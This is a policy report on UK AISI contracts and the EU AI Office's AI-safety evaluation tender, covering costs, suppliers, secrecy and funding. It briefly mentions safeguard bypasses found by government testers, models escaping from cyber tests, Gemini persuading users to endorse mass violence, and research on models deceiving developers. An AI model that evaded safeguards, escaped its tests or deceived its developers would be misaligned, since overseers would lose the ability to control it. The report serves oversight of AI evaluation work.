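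Under AISI's contract with Pattern Labs (now Irregular), quoted by the trade news site PublicTechnology, the firm's research team would spend the first month agreeing on a plan with AISI's researchers. It would then deliver advice, reports, code and datasets continuously and meet one of the researchers every week. In *AI Specific Attacks and Safeguards* on BidStats, DSIT gives only examples of the products the supplier "may produce", including sets of harmful requests that a model should refuse.

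This flexibility is useful because the field moves fast. Meta's Llama 2, one of the models AISI wanted to study, was already more than a year old when the work began in September 2024. But with no fixed list of products, an outsider can't tell whether Pattern Labs delivered enough. The nearest thing to a quality standard is in Contracts Finder (2024), where DSIT asked the firm to justify why its evaluations were robust and the whole set was comprehensive.

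Find a Tender gives only "an excerpt" of the deliverables for the chemical and biological evaluations contract that Deloitte won, and refers bidders to a procurement platform for the rest. The excerpt includes "compliance evaluations", which presumably measure how often a model goes along with harmful requests. It also includes calibrating automated graders, which means adjusting the software that marks a model's answers until its marks agree with experts' marks.

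AISI's researchers steer much of this work as it goes along, so the suppliers are closer to extra staff than to outside auditors. Even for the laboratory uplift study, DSIT wanted the supplier to develop the project "in close iteration" with AISI, according to Find a Tender.

### Who owns the tests and who may publish

Under the standard terms, the buyer owns anything new that a supplier creates. The supplier may use it only to fulfil the contract, and only while the contract lasts. If a firm writes 100 hacking tasks for AISI on these terms, it can't sell them to OpenAI or the US government afterwards, though its staff keep the experience.

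A supplier keeps the tools it had already built. The buyer gets a permanent, free licence to use and change them as far as it needs to, including alongside a replacement supplier's work. This makes AISI less dependent on any one firm, but it could discourage firms from bringing their best tools.

Faculty got better terms in its December 2024 order. AISI owns the new material, but DSIT gave Faculty a permanent licence to reuse it, as long as Faculty tells AISI first and AISI doesn't refuse "with reasonable justification". If AISI wants to stimulate the market, as DSIT wrote when it hired Capgemini, these terms are better than the standard ones, because a supplier could turn publicly funded work into a product for other customers and AISI could still block the reuse of anything dangerous.

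AISI has given its lawyers more generous terms. Under DSIT's *Framework Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Call-Off Schedules)* (2024), the law firm Dentons owns what it writes and AISI receives a licence. The government can evidently depart from its usual rule on ownership when a profession expects it to.

DSIT also controls publication, so much of the secrecy is its choice. RAND had to prepare a public version of its work and another with the sensitive passages left in, but DSIT decides whether and how to publish. Under the standard terms, a supplier can't publicise the contract without written consent. The government, however, can disclose a supplier's confidential information if it reasonably considers this necessary for its public functions. When it answers information requests, its decision about what to release "does not need to be reasonable".

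### Security, conflicts of interest and liability

The standard terms require suppliers to keep government data on secure systems and to erase it on request. Staff must pass vetting in line with the buyer's security policy. These are ordinary rules for government contractors, and none deals with problems specific to testing AI. For example, a tester who sends a secret question to a commercial chatbot also reveals it to the company that runs the chatbot. The general duty of confidentiality may cover this, but a specific rule would be safer.

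Buyers can add further schedules to an RM6200 contract, including one on background checks and one on "secret matters", according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* by the Government Commercial Agency (GCA), which runs the system. DSIT used neither in the five order forms. It also left the standard security schedule out of Faculty's October 2024 order, although that work involved mapping ways to bypass the safeguards of commercial models. This fits DSIT's early plan to keep the most sensitive tests inside government, but it could also be an oversight.

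The purchasing framework that AISI planned in 2025 would have required suppliers to handle material marked "official-sensitive" and hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, according to Find a Tender. The certificate covers basic defences, such as firewalls and software updates. These would deter many thieves, but probably not a foreign intelligence service that wanted AISI's attack methods.

The standard terms on conflicts of interest are strict but vague. A supplier must avoid actual and potential conflicts and report any that arise, and the buyer can end the contract immediately. The most obvious conflict in this field is a supplier also working for AI companies, as Irregular does, but none of the five order forms adds a term about it. AISI may well ask suppliers about such clients in private, but suppliers report conflicts to the government, not the public. AISI and Dentons agreed to decide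 how to handle conflicts separately for each task. That approach could suit evaluators too, since a firm that works for OpenAI might still be a good choice to test a Google model.

Liability gives suppliers little incentive to be accurate. The standard terms cap a supplier's annual liability and exclude indirect losses. Suppose a faulty test leads AISI to underestimate a model, and a criminal then uses the model to attack a hospital. The hospital would have no rights under the contract, and DSIT would probably struggle to show a direct loss. The supplier's main concern would be losing future work.

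The limit depends on the estimated charges for the year. For another purchasing system, Crown Commercial Service's *Core Terms* set it at £1 million or 150% of those charges, whichever is greater. If RM6200 uses the same formula, RAND's limit is £1 million, nearly three times the value of its contract.

Rethink's form seems to contain a mistake on this point. DSIT entered estimated charges of £817,500, but the award notice values the contract at £545,000. The first figure is exactly 150% of the second, so someone may have applied the percentage too early. Applying it again would set Rethink's limit at about £1.23 million, which is higher than it should be.

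### What DSIT blacks out

In RAND's form, DSIT blacked out the estimated yearly charges, the payment for each deliverable and RAND's entire tender. It also listed the technical bid and the cost breakdown as commercially sensitive. Hiding the yearly charges protects little, because the contract lasted six months and its value is public. The split between the five payments would be more informative, because it would show how much of the money depended on the final framework.

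DSIT agreed to treat the bid and the costs as sensitive for the duration of "The Contract", which ended in July, so DSIT may now have weaker grounds for refusing a freedom of information request. The Crown Prosecution Service, by contrast, agreed to protect its supplier's prices permanently.

Some of the other redactions are hard to defend. In Faculty's December 2024 form, DSIT hid the company's address, its registration number and the contract's dates under section 40 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects personal data. DSIT had already published the same address and number in the October form. The Trail of Bits form is even more heavily redacted, with little visible beyond the names of the two parties and the standard terms.

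These gaps make even counting the contracts difficult. The December form could belong to a third Faculty contract that is missing from the award notices. Or it could belong to the first, which also had a three-month term, if someone typed the wrong year. The Trail of Bits form may be for the firm's direct award of January 2024 or for later work.

### Are there good reasons for secrecy?

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves private. In Stotles' *aisi dsit offensive cyber capability and agent safeguards measurement*, DSIT asked for "non-public" hacking scenarios, some for single skills and others simulating a whole attack. Companies train models on vast amounts of text from the internet, so a published test can end up in the training data. Suppose a model can really solve 40% of the tasks in a test of 100. If it has seen the solutions to 25 of them and now gets all of those right,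 its expected score is

25 + 0.40 × 75 = 55%.

The government would think the model more capable than it is. The error could be more dangerous in tests of safeguards. A company could train its model to refuse every request on a published list, and the model would look safe even if it still answered the same requests when they were reworded.

Published tests could also help attackers. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found ways past Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, which the companies then strengthened, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Publishing the methods before the safeguards were strengthened would have helped criminals. The need for secrecy can end quickly once a flaw is fixed, and OpenAI fixed the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. But questions about biological weapons may stay sensitive for years.

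None of this justifies hiding a contract's dates or price, which can't contaminate training data. A supplier may have a fair reason to keep its daily rates from rivals, and a detailed description of the work could tell an adversary what the government fears. But DSIT's redactions don't match how dangerous the work is. It hid the charges for RAND's policy study and published those for Rethink's hacking tests. This may be because Rethink told DSIT it had no commercially sensitive information.

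Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't judge whether AISI paid a reasonable amount for a test they know nothing about, or whether the supplier had a reason to be lenient with a particular company. A private test can contain wrong answers for years because so few people see it. DSIT also controls publication, so a supplier can't simply publish an unwelcome finding.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) could release much more without revealing its tests. It already publishes some of its own research, and in June 2026 it released parts of the software behind its evaluations. It could also publish some of its suppliers' work, such as Pattern Labs' explanation of why its evaluations are robust, with the questions removed, and list the AI companies that each supplier works for.

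## The EU tender for help in enforcing the AI Act

The AI Office put much of the outside help it wanted into one tender, whereas AISI used at least 28 contracts. "Technical Assistance for AI Safety", reference number EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032, has six lots and an estimated value of €9.33 million. The formal buyer is DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, which includes the AI Office. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The contractors are to help the AI Office monitor companies and evaluate models under Articles 89, 92 and 93 of the AI Act.

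### Six lots and two totals

The Commission announced the tender in April 2025. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported a total of €9,080,000 and expected the search for contractors to begin "soon". On 2 May, MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) described the tender as already open, but the bidding came later. The European Commission published the notice with the deadline, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), on 10 July. It gave firms until 25 August and estimated the value at €9,330,000.

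The July figure is the better total because it comes from the notice that firms were answering. The budgets of the individual lots are only available from the earlier version. SamuelK (2025) listed them on the forum LessWrong in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, and they add up to €9.08 million. It is unclear which lots received the extra €250,000, so some of the budgets below may be slightly too low.

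| Lot | Subject | Budget | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8m | €600,000 |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2.0m | €667,000 |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8m | €600,000 |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2m | €400,000 |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1.2m | €400,000 |
| 6 | Software for testing agents | €1.08m | €360,000 |

"Loss of control" means AI systems becoming too autonomous or deceptive for people to direct. Sociotechnical risks are wider harms to society, such as discrimination and threats to health or free speech.

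The yearly averages assume that every contract lasts three years, as those for Lots 1 and 5 do. On the same assumption, the July total comes to

€9.33 million ÷ (6 lots × 3 years) ≈ €518,000

per lot per year, or about half a million euros.

The Commission allocated 20% of the lot budgets to CBRN risks, whereas chemical and biological evaluations make up 7% of AISI's contracts. One likely reason is that the Commission, unlike the UK government, has no defence laboratories to run the most sensitive tests. None of AISI's 28 contracts is mainly about discrimination or free speech, but the AI Office has to cover these subjects because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes risks to fundamental rights and society as a whole.

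All these figures are estimates made before the bidding. The winners may have offered lower prices, and the Commission may order less work than it budgeted for. Reporters have found some of the winners' names in EU procurement records, but the signed prices, the number of bids and the payments so far are unclear.

### What the contractors have to do

The five lots on specific risks share six tasks, listed in the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The amount of work on each task varies by lot.

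The contractors first hold risk modelling workshops with the AI Office. These should produce a risk model, a set of scenarios and thresholds, which guide the choice of tests. For CBRN risks, a scenario might be a chemistry student who tries to make a nerve agent with a chatbot's help. The threshold might be the share of difficult steps that the student could complete only with that help.

The work on thresholds may be the most influential part of the tender. The AI Act doesn't specify how much help with a nerve agent is too much, so someone has to propose a number. A threshold from a workshop has no legal force of its own, but the AI Office could well use it to decide which models to investigate.

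Next, the contractors develop new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". Privacy keeps the questions out of companies' training data, as it does for AISI's tests. But the Commission is a regulator, and if it fined a company because of a secret test, the company's lawyers would demand to see the test. The Commission might have to show them at least some of the questions, which would then be of little use for testing that company's next model. The contractors would therefore be wise to write more questions than the AI Office needs at any one time.

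The third task is to fit existing public tests into the risk framework. SecureBio (2026), a non-profit that works on biological threats, will contribute its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. It will also write custom tests for scenarios that existing tests don't cover, and compare models' results with those of human experts. Reusing tests costs little and lets the AI Office compare a new model's score with older results. The main drawback is that developers can also study public tests.

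The contractors also have to write a reference procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments. This sounds like paperwork, but test results can depend heavily on details that testers often leave out. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%. Another who allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report

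1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

Two tests of the same model can both be right, yet produce different results, only one of which would alarm a regulator. The charity Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a general problem in which scores for the same model on the same test vary because nobody recorded the conditions. A common template would let the AI Office compare models from different companies and make its findings easier to defend.

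The fifth task is to carry out complex evaluations on demand, including red teaming and uplift studies, so the AI Office can wait until a model worries it before ordering a study. The budgets will cover only a few of these studies. AISI's cyber uplift contract with RAND Europe was worth £692,955, which is more than Lot 2's average annual budget. Imperial College's laboratory study for AISI, at £210,281, would use more than a third of a year's budget for Lot 1. Unless the Commission has set money aside for on-demand work, the same budgets must also pay for the contractors' five other tasks.

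Finally, the contractors regularly brief the AI Office on new models, incidents, safeguards and "elicitation techniques", which are ways of getting a model to show its full abilities. The briefings matter because the contracts are long enough that a risk model from a workshop in early 2026 could be badly out of date by 2028. A test that uses old elicitation techniques will also make a model look weaker than it is.

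Unlike the other five lots, Lot 6 pays for software, cloud infrastructure support and a method for evaluating agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, for example by using a web browser. Testing an agent requires a simulated computer for it to work on, a record of everything it does and a way to score the outcome. Contractors on the other five lots could share these tools, which is probably why the Commission bought them separately. If the software arrives late, those contractors will have to build their own or delay their tests of agents.

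### Who won

| Lot | Leader | Other known suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN | FAR.AI | SecureBio, SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights, EquiStamp |
| 2. Cyber offence | Capgemini | Wavestone, LNE |
| 3. Loss of control | Unknown | METR, EquiStamp, Epoch AI |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | Unknown | FAR.AI, probably Apart Research |
| 5. Sociotechnical | Technopolis Group | TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark |
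| 6. Agent testing software | Unknown | Unknown |

FAR.AI, a research non-profit founded in 2022, leads the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) says that FAR.AI will provide threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models over three years. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, and the other three organisations are subcontractors. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, works on threat modelling, Nemesys Insights supplies expertise on CBRN weapons, and EquiStamp helps to build the tests.

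SecureBio lists the subcontractors as members of the consortium, which blurs the difference between them and the partners in the joint bid. Partners normally share responsibility to the buyer for the whole contract, while a subcontractor answers to the firm that hired it.

The evidence for Lot 3 comes from The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026), which found in procurement records that the Commission had hired METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI for work on loss of control. The article doesn't mention a lot number, but the subject matches Lot 3's, and the Commission awarded the contracts in late 2025, a few months after bidding closed. It is unclear whether the three bid together.

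METR, based in Berkeley, California, studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. EquiStamp is an American company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems. Epoch AI, a non-profit, tracks developments in AI, work that would suit briefing officials. The Irish Times reports that the external researchers will build tools to help officials judge how the risk from powerful models is changing.

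The name of Lot 4's leader is missing. FAR.AI does red teaming as a subcontractor. Founders Pledge also describes a six-month task force at Apart Research, another non-profit, which ran manipulation evaluations for the AI Office ahead of August 2026. Apart's work is probably connected to Lot 4. Charitable grants fund part of the work at both FAR.AI and Apart.

FAR.AI had already shown that such tests can reveal problems that direct requests miss. It found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though the model refused when asked directly for the same thing. Google then built its own manipulation evaluations and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge.

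The policy consultancy Technopolis Group leads the sociotechnical work. Its partners include TNO, a Dutch research organisation; Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that examines algorithms for bias; and academics from Leiden and Oxford. According to Technopolis Group's announcement, *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*, the project started with a meeting in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028. The announcement's full title also includes the tender's name and the subject of Lot 5.

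Technopolis had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. That experience probably helped its bid. Technopolis now helps check whether companies follow the code. Its earlier work could make the checks more consistent, but it may also make the firm slow to notice the code's weaknesses.

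The winner of the cyber lot took longest to become public. Capgemini (2026) announced on 5 November 2026 that it would lead a consortium with the consultancy Wavestone and LNE, France's national laboratory for measurement and testing. That was more than 14 months after bidding closed and nine months after FAR.AI's announcement. Capgemini may have signed the contract much earlier and waited to publicise it. If it signed only shortly before the announcement, the AI Office had no contractor for its largest lot when its enforcement powers began in August.

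Capgemini's tasks follow the tender closely and include modelling new risks, building evaluation tools and carrying out assessments on demand. Woollacott (2026), in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, adds that the consortium aims to standardise tests of how well models find and exploit software flaws. Under the contract, the consortium gives the AI Office methods and evidence. The article's subheading suggests that the programme could lead to mandatory technical audits before the most capable models go on sale in the EU, but the contract doesn't require them, and a general requirement for government audits before release would probably need new legislation.

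### Specialists and consultancies

SamuelK, who works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, had warned that AI tenders routinely go to "the same standard consultants". According to SamuelK, these consultants know the paperwork but not the subject, and win because AI safety organisations don't apply. The company stood to gain from more bidders, though it offered free help this time.

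Specialist non-profits won the CBRN lot and at least part of the work on loss of control, while large or established consultancies lead the cyber and sociotechnical lots. This split may reflect expertise rather than paperwork. Capgemini has a cybersecurity business and Technopolis has long experience of policy research, but few consultancies had studied whether a model might deceive its developers.

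The rules made it hard for small groups to bid alone. SamuelK advised organisations with fewer than 15 people to find a partner, and said that every bidder needed at least one significant earlier project. Most of the known winners are in consortia. Joining a consortium lets a small team of biologists take part without managing an EU contract, but the team then depends on the consortium's leader to manage it.

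Organisations from outside the EU could also take part, although the details are less certain because SamuelK's answer relied partly on an AI-generated summary of the tender. An organisation's country determined whether it could bid directly, but subcontractors only had to pass checks on sanctions and misconduct. American organisations, including METR, SecureBio and EquiStamp, won a substantial part of the work.

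Several suppliers work for more than one government. SaferAI and Capgemini both have contracts with AISI, and SecureBio had already won a contract for biological evaluations from CAISI in the United States. A supplier that has solved a problem for one government can solve it faster for the next. But if three governments rely on the same biologists, they may share blind spots, and agreement between their results would be weaker evidence than it appears.

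### How far the money goes

At least 16 organisations, not counting universities, have a share of the tender. If they split the €9.33 million equally, each would get about €583,000 over three years, or €194,000 a year. The true average may be lower, because the unknown leaders of Lots 3 and 4 and the winner of Lot 6 may be additional organisations.

Lot 1, the CBRN lot, has an average budget of €600,000 a year. If a specialist costs €150,000 a year, including office and computing costs, that would pay for four full-time people, spread over six organisations and four kinds of weapon. They could run workshops, adapt existing tests and write some new ones, but a single large experiment would take up much of their year.

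AISI's 28 contracts, awarded over only two years, are worth more than three times as much as the EU tender. Its two £5 million contracts are together worth more than the whole tender. These figures are the values of the contracts and the tender, not the amounts spent.

The effect on suppliers depends on their size. Capgemini had revenue of €22.5 billion in 2025, or more than €2 million an hour. Lot 2's entire budget is less than an hour's revenue, and Capgemini must pay its partners out of it. The company is unlikely to reorganise its business around the AI Office, though it may value the contract as a reference when selling AI security services to others.

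A few hundred thousand euros a year can pay for several researchers at a small non-profit and determine what they work on. Hiring is also easier with three years of funding than with the two- or three-month contracts AISI signed in early 2024. The tender is therefore more likely to shape the work of specialist evaluators than of big consultancies, though it is probably too small to support many new specialist evaluators.

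The Commission's schedule was slow for this field. About nine months passed between the first announcement and the start of the sociotechnical project in January 2026. The contractors then had seven months before the Commission could use its enforcement powers. That was enough time for workshops and first versions of some tests. The public can't tell which deliverables were ready, because the tests are private and the suppliers' announcements describe planned work.

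### Grants for new evaluation methods

The Commission has also funded research on evaluation through Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Ideal-ist's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks* describes a €7 million call for two projects, each expected to receive between €3 million and €4 million, which is more than the value of any lot in the tender.

One aim of the tender was to help the AI Office evaluate general-purpose models. Applicants could propose ways to forecast new abilities, measure the potential for misuse in areas such as cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, or explain how abilities arise inside a model. They also had to produce example tests.

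The call drew 28 proposals by its deadline of 2 October 2025. Independent experts judged 20 of them good enough to fund, but the Commission selected only two and put one on a reserve list. Applicants had requested a total of €75.2 million for the 20 proposals, almost 11 times the budget. Seven proposals scored at least 14 out of 15, so at least five of those were not funded, unless the one in reserve later received money.

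This suggests that Europe has more researchers who want to work on evaluation than the EU is funding, but it doesn't show that they could do the AI Office's work. The experts were judging research plans, and a good idea for a new method needs much more work before it becomes a test that a regulator can use against a company. The projects are supposed to start with a basic concept and end with a method that works in realistic conditions, which usually takes years.

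The call differed from the tender in two other ways. Horizon projects normally have to publish their results, and the selected teams will share their tests with AI companies as well as public bodies. The AI Office can use these tests, but they can't replace its private ones.

Eligibility was also narrower than for the tender, under which American evaluators could win work. The call was open to organisations in the EU and eight other countries, including the UK, Canada and South Korea, but not the United States. The Commission seems to have bought expertise from anywhere to meet immediate needs, while using research money to develop its own and its partners' expertise. It is unclear which two projects won.

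### The 2026 Action Plan

In July 2026 the Commission went further and proposed to build up evaluators in Europe. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (COM(2026) 577) observes that most leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and calls it "a matter of urgency" to have some of this expertise and its infrastructure within the EU.

The main commitment is a dedicated call to set up an "EU evaluation capacity for AI models", which must cover cybersecurity and could cover other areas, such as biotechnology. The European Commission expects the capacity to be operating in 2027. It would test models' abilities and safeguards, give early warning of new risks and support the AI Office's work as a regulator. It is unclear how much funding the capacity will get, or whether the Commission will fund one new organisation or a network of existing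 ones.

Under the tender, contractors work for the AI Office, while the planned capacity would also help AI companies comply with the Act by giving them a European option for outside evaluation. Companies might then pay for some of its tests, which would make it less dependent on public money. But an evaluator that wants a company's business has a reason to be lenient, and this one would also supply evidence to the company's regulator. The Commission says the capacity would not certify that models comply with the law, which reduces this conflict of interest but does not remove it.

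A European evaluator could also take over tests that the tender's contractors have built. The contracts for Lots 1 and 5 run for three years, so they should overlap with the new evaluator's work for a year or two. That would leave time for a handover if the Commission owns the tests and has good documentation for them. If it doesn't, the new evaluator may have to rebuild the tests with less experienced staff.

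The Action Plan's other two projects are mainly for defenders. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are to set up a secure platform by the end of 2026, where operators of power grids and other critical services can test how well AI models protect their systems. Participants will pay their own costs and arrange their own access to the models. The Commission wants to adapt existing cyber ranges and build new ones only for sectors that have none. The platform won't check whether models comply with the AI Act, so its cost shouldn't count as spending on frontier model assessment.

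The other project, also due by the end of 2026, is a guide to how AI companies should give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber abilities. It will create no new legal duties. The Commission will also explore joint procurement, in which several governments or EU bodies buy access to such models together. This would direct public money to frontier companies rather than to the organisations that test their models.

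The Commission intends to propose criteria for outside evaluators under the Code of Practice. This is the plan's cheapest promise, but it could have the largest effect on the market. Companies that follow the code have to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, and give the AI Office any resulting reports. The AI Office has already published a workshop report on evaluators' qualifications and independence, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

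The criteria will therefore help determine who can sell evaluations to some of the richest companies in the world. If five companies each spent €2 million a year on outside evaluations, they would spend more in one year than the tender provides in three. Strict rules on independence might exclude evaluators that already earn much of their income from AI companies, but requiring a lot of experience would favour the established American organisations that the Commission wants Europe to rely on less.

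## Statements by suppliers and funders: who else pays the evaluators

Some of the evaluators that work for AISI and the AI Office get far more money from investors, charities or AI companies than from either government body. Most public information about this money comes from those who give or receive it, and they choose what to announce. A start-up benefits from sounding indispensable to its customers, and a charity benefits from showing that its grants filled a gap.

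### Irregular and its investors

Irregular started in 2023 as Pattern Labs, and AISI first hired it under that name in January 2024. Irregular (2025) announced that by September 2025 it had raised $80 million, in a round led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and had reached "millions in annual revenue".

Irregular's two known AISI contracts were worth about £750,000 (roughly $1 million) in total. Investors put in about 80 times as much, but they are paying for future growth, so revenue is a fairer comparison. The second contract, which ran for up to nine months, was worth about $600,000. That could have been up to 30% of Irregular's revenue that year if the firm earned $2 million, or up to 6% if it earned $10 million. Either revenue figure would fit "millions". AISI may have mattered more at the start, when the firm was about a year old and probably had few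 customers to show investors.

Irregular mentions OpenAI and Anthropic most often as customers. Google and Meta also used it, which became known after models escaped from its cyber tests in 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

Irregular wrote in 2025 that its work "already shapes industry standards". Its evidence was that OpenAI cites Irregular's evaluations in system cards, the documents in which a company describes a new model's abilities and risks. The citations show that OpenAI used the tests, but not that the tests changed any of its decisions. Irregular also calls itself a "partner" to the UK government in *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, though it is a paid supplier. Press coverage adds little independent support. SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025) repeats most of the announcement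 and mistakes one investor's company, Eon, for the energy group E.ON.

Alice, a similar firm that red-teams models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere, raised even more, $140 million in August 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*. It has no known contract from AISI or the AI Office. Investors evidently expect AI companies and other private customers to pay for this kind of work.

### How SOLVE scores a hacking test

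Irregular says the UK government and Anthropic both use its SOLVE framework, which rates the difficulty of hacking challenges. A government needs such ratings because a model that solves 60 of 100 challenges is worrying only if the challenges are hard. Irregular wants to use SOLVE to report, for example, that a model reliably solves challenges at level 3, struggles at level 5 and fails at level 7.

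Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* explains the method. Someone who already knows the solution gives the challenge a score from 0 to 10 on each of four components:

- **Code analysis:** how much code there is and how hard it is to understand.
- **Vulnerability discovery:** how complicated the flaws are and how widely they are spread through the code.
- **Exploit development:** how hard it is to turn the known flaws into a working attack.
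- **Expert knowledge:** how much the solver must know about a special subject, such as cryptography.

A formula then combines the four scores into one that stays close to the highest. Suppose a challenge scores 8 for exploit development and 3 for everything else. SOLVE scores it close to 8, in the "hard" band, which usually requires an expert. The average, 4.25, would put it in the "medium" band, suitable for an experienced security researcher. The higher score makes sense because an attacker who can't write the exploit gains nothing from understanding the code.

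Irregular checked SOLVE against 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian hacking competition with 2,073 registered teams. SOLVE's scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge and 72% of the variation in how long the first team took (both on a logarithmic scale). No rating could do much better, because each of these two measures accounted for only 88% of the variation in the other.

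This is encouraging, but 16 is a small number, and Irregular chose the challenges and scored them after the competition. The check would be stronger if outside experts scored new challenges before anyone had tried them. Irregular warns that two experts may score the same challenge differently.

It also warns, more importantly for governments, that a task's difficulty may differ for humans and models. A flaw hidden in 50,000 lines of code gets a high score because people read slowly. A model might find that flaw in minutes and still fail at a task that a human beginner finds easy. A high SOLVE score is therefore good evidence that a model can save a skilled attacker time, but weaker evidence that it could replace one.

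The original framework doesn't cover simulated attacks on whole networks, so it couldn't rate AISI's 32-step corporate attack. A newer version, presented in Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, does cover them. It adds reconnaissance, staying hidden, deceiving people and planning to the original skills of finding and exploiting flaws. The evaluator scores each step of the attack separately. If a step scores 3.0 for exploit development, 3.0 for staying hidden and nothing else, the combined score is

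ln(e³ + e³ − 1) ≈ 3.7.

The same formula combines the steps, and the evaluator then adds as many as two points for planning. Irregular tried this on a simulated operation based on the methods of APT29, a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence. The hardest step scored 3.4 and the whole operation scored 5.4, a difference that testing each task in isolation would miss.

Irregular hasn't said which part of the UK government uses SOLVE, or for what. AISI is the obvious candidate. Anyone may use and adapt SOLVE as long as they credit Irregular and share their version on the same terms, so using it doesn't tie the government to the firm. The firm gains mainly in reputation, since customers may prefer the company that wrote the scale.

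### Charities that pay for government tests

FAR.AI, which leads the EU's CBRN lot, relies mainly on donors. It announced that it had secured more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). The main supporters include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large American funder of AI safety work, and Schmidt Sciences. Commitments can cover several years, so FAR.AI may not have received all the money yet.

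FAR.AI says on its page *Grantmaking* that it funds its grants to other researchers with a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy.

The EU contract is small compared with FAR.AI's operating budget. Impala's *FAR AI INC*, an entry in a database of non-profits, lists that budget as $7.1 million. If FAR.AI kept half of the CBRN lot's average yearly budget and divided the rest among its five partners and subcontractors, it would receive €300,000 a year (about $350,000), or 5% of its operating budget. FAR.AI planned to double its research staff to more than 30 in 2026, so the share may be lower now.

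Charities also pay for some of the work that the AI Office needs. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge directed $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for manipulation tests meant for the office. Of the total, $200,000 came from individual donors in the Founders Pledge community and the rest from its fund for global catastrophic risks. The two grants come to about €600,000 (at $1.17 to the euro), which is 50% more in six months than the average of €400,000 a year that the Commission budgeted for the EU's manipulation lot.

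One explanation is that the contract is too small for the work. Another is that a three-year contract may pay out too slowly to produce the results Founders Pledge wanted before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. In either case, the contract's value understates what the tests cost. A commercial firm might struggle to compete with non-profits whose donors cover part of their expenses. The AI Office gets more tests for its money but depends on donors who could change their priorities next year.

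Founders Pledge has a reason to stress the shortage, because it is asking people to donate. It wrote that AISI, CAISI and the AI Office need outside expertise "simply to fulfil their basic mandates". This is plausible for the AI Office, which has 38 people working on AI safety, but less plausible for AISI, which has more than 100 technical specialists.

The charity is also trying to protect one of the buyers. It gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and communications to defend the UK's AI safety institutions, which the charity believes have lost political support under the current government. Philanthropists are therefore paying to help maintain government demand for evaluations, though $100,000 is tiny compared with AISI's budget.

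Apart Research also runs weekend research competitions and fellowships, but its *About* now describes its research as focused on harmful manipulation. This matches what the AI Office wants to buy. Government demand may have shaped Apart's agenda, or Apart may have chosen the subject first and then found a customer for it.

SecureBio's income is harder to trace because it does not state the value of its contracts with the AI Office and CAISI. It also works for Anthropic and has received a grant from a fund that AI companies support.

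### Money from AI companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists in 2023. Their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, now runs it. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 organisations that received more than $5 million in total, an average of more than $450,000 each. More than 100 had applied.

Five of the 11 also have government work described above. Faculty and FutureHouse have had contracts with AISI, and FAR.AI, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights belong to the EU's CBRN lot. The grants cover subjects similar to those of the government work, such as automated red teaming for biological risks at Faculty. A government that buys from these organisations probably benefits from methods that AI companies helped to pay for.

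The fund makes evaluators somewhat less dependent on individual companies, because no single company pays a particular grantee. But a grantee that hopes for another grant may still prefer not to embarrass the fund's sponsors. This incentive is probably weak, since the fund has only a little over $10 million in total and has already given away much of it.

Philanthropic money is also partly tied to the AI industry. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's next wave of safety funding depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies. If AI companies lose much of their value, evaluators could lose customers and donors at the same time. Government contracts may then be worth more to evaluators than their usual share of income suggests.

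#### Apollo Research

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, grew without much visible government money. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count it among the firms that have formed around AISI, but it holds none of AISI's 28 known contracts.

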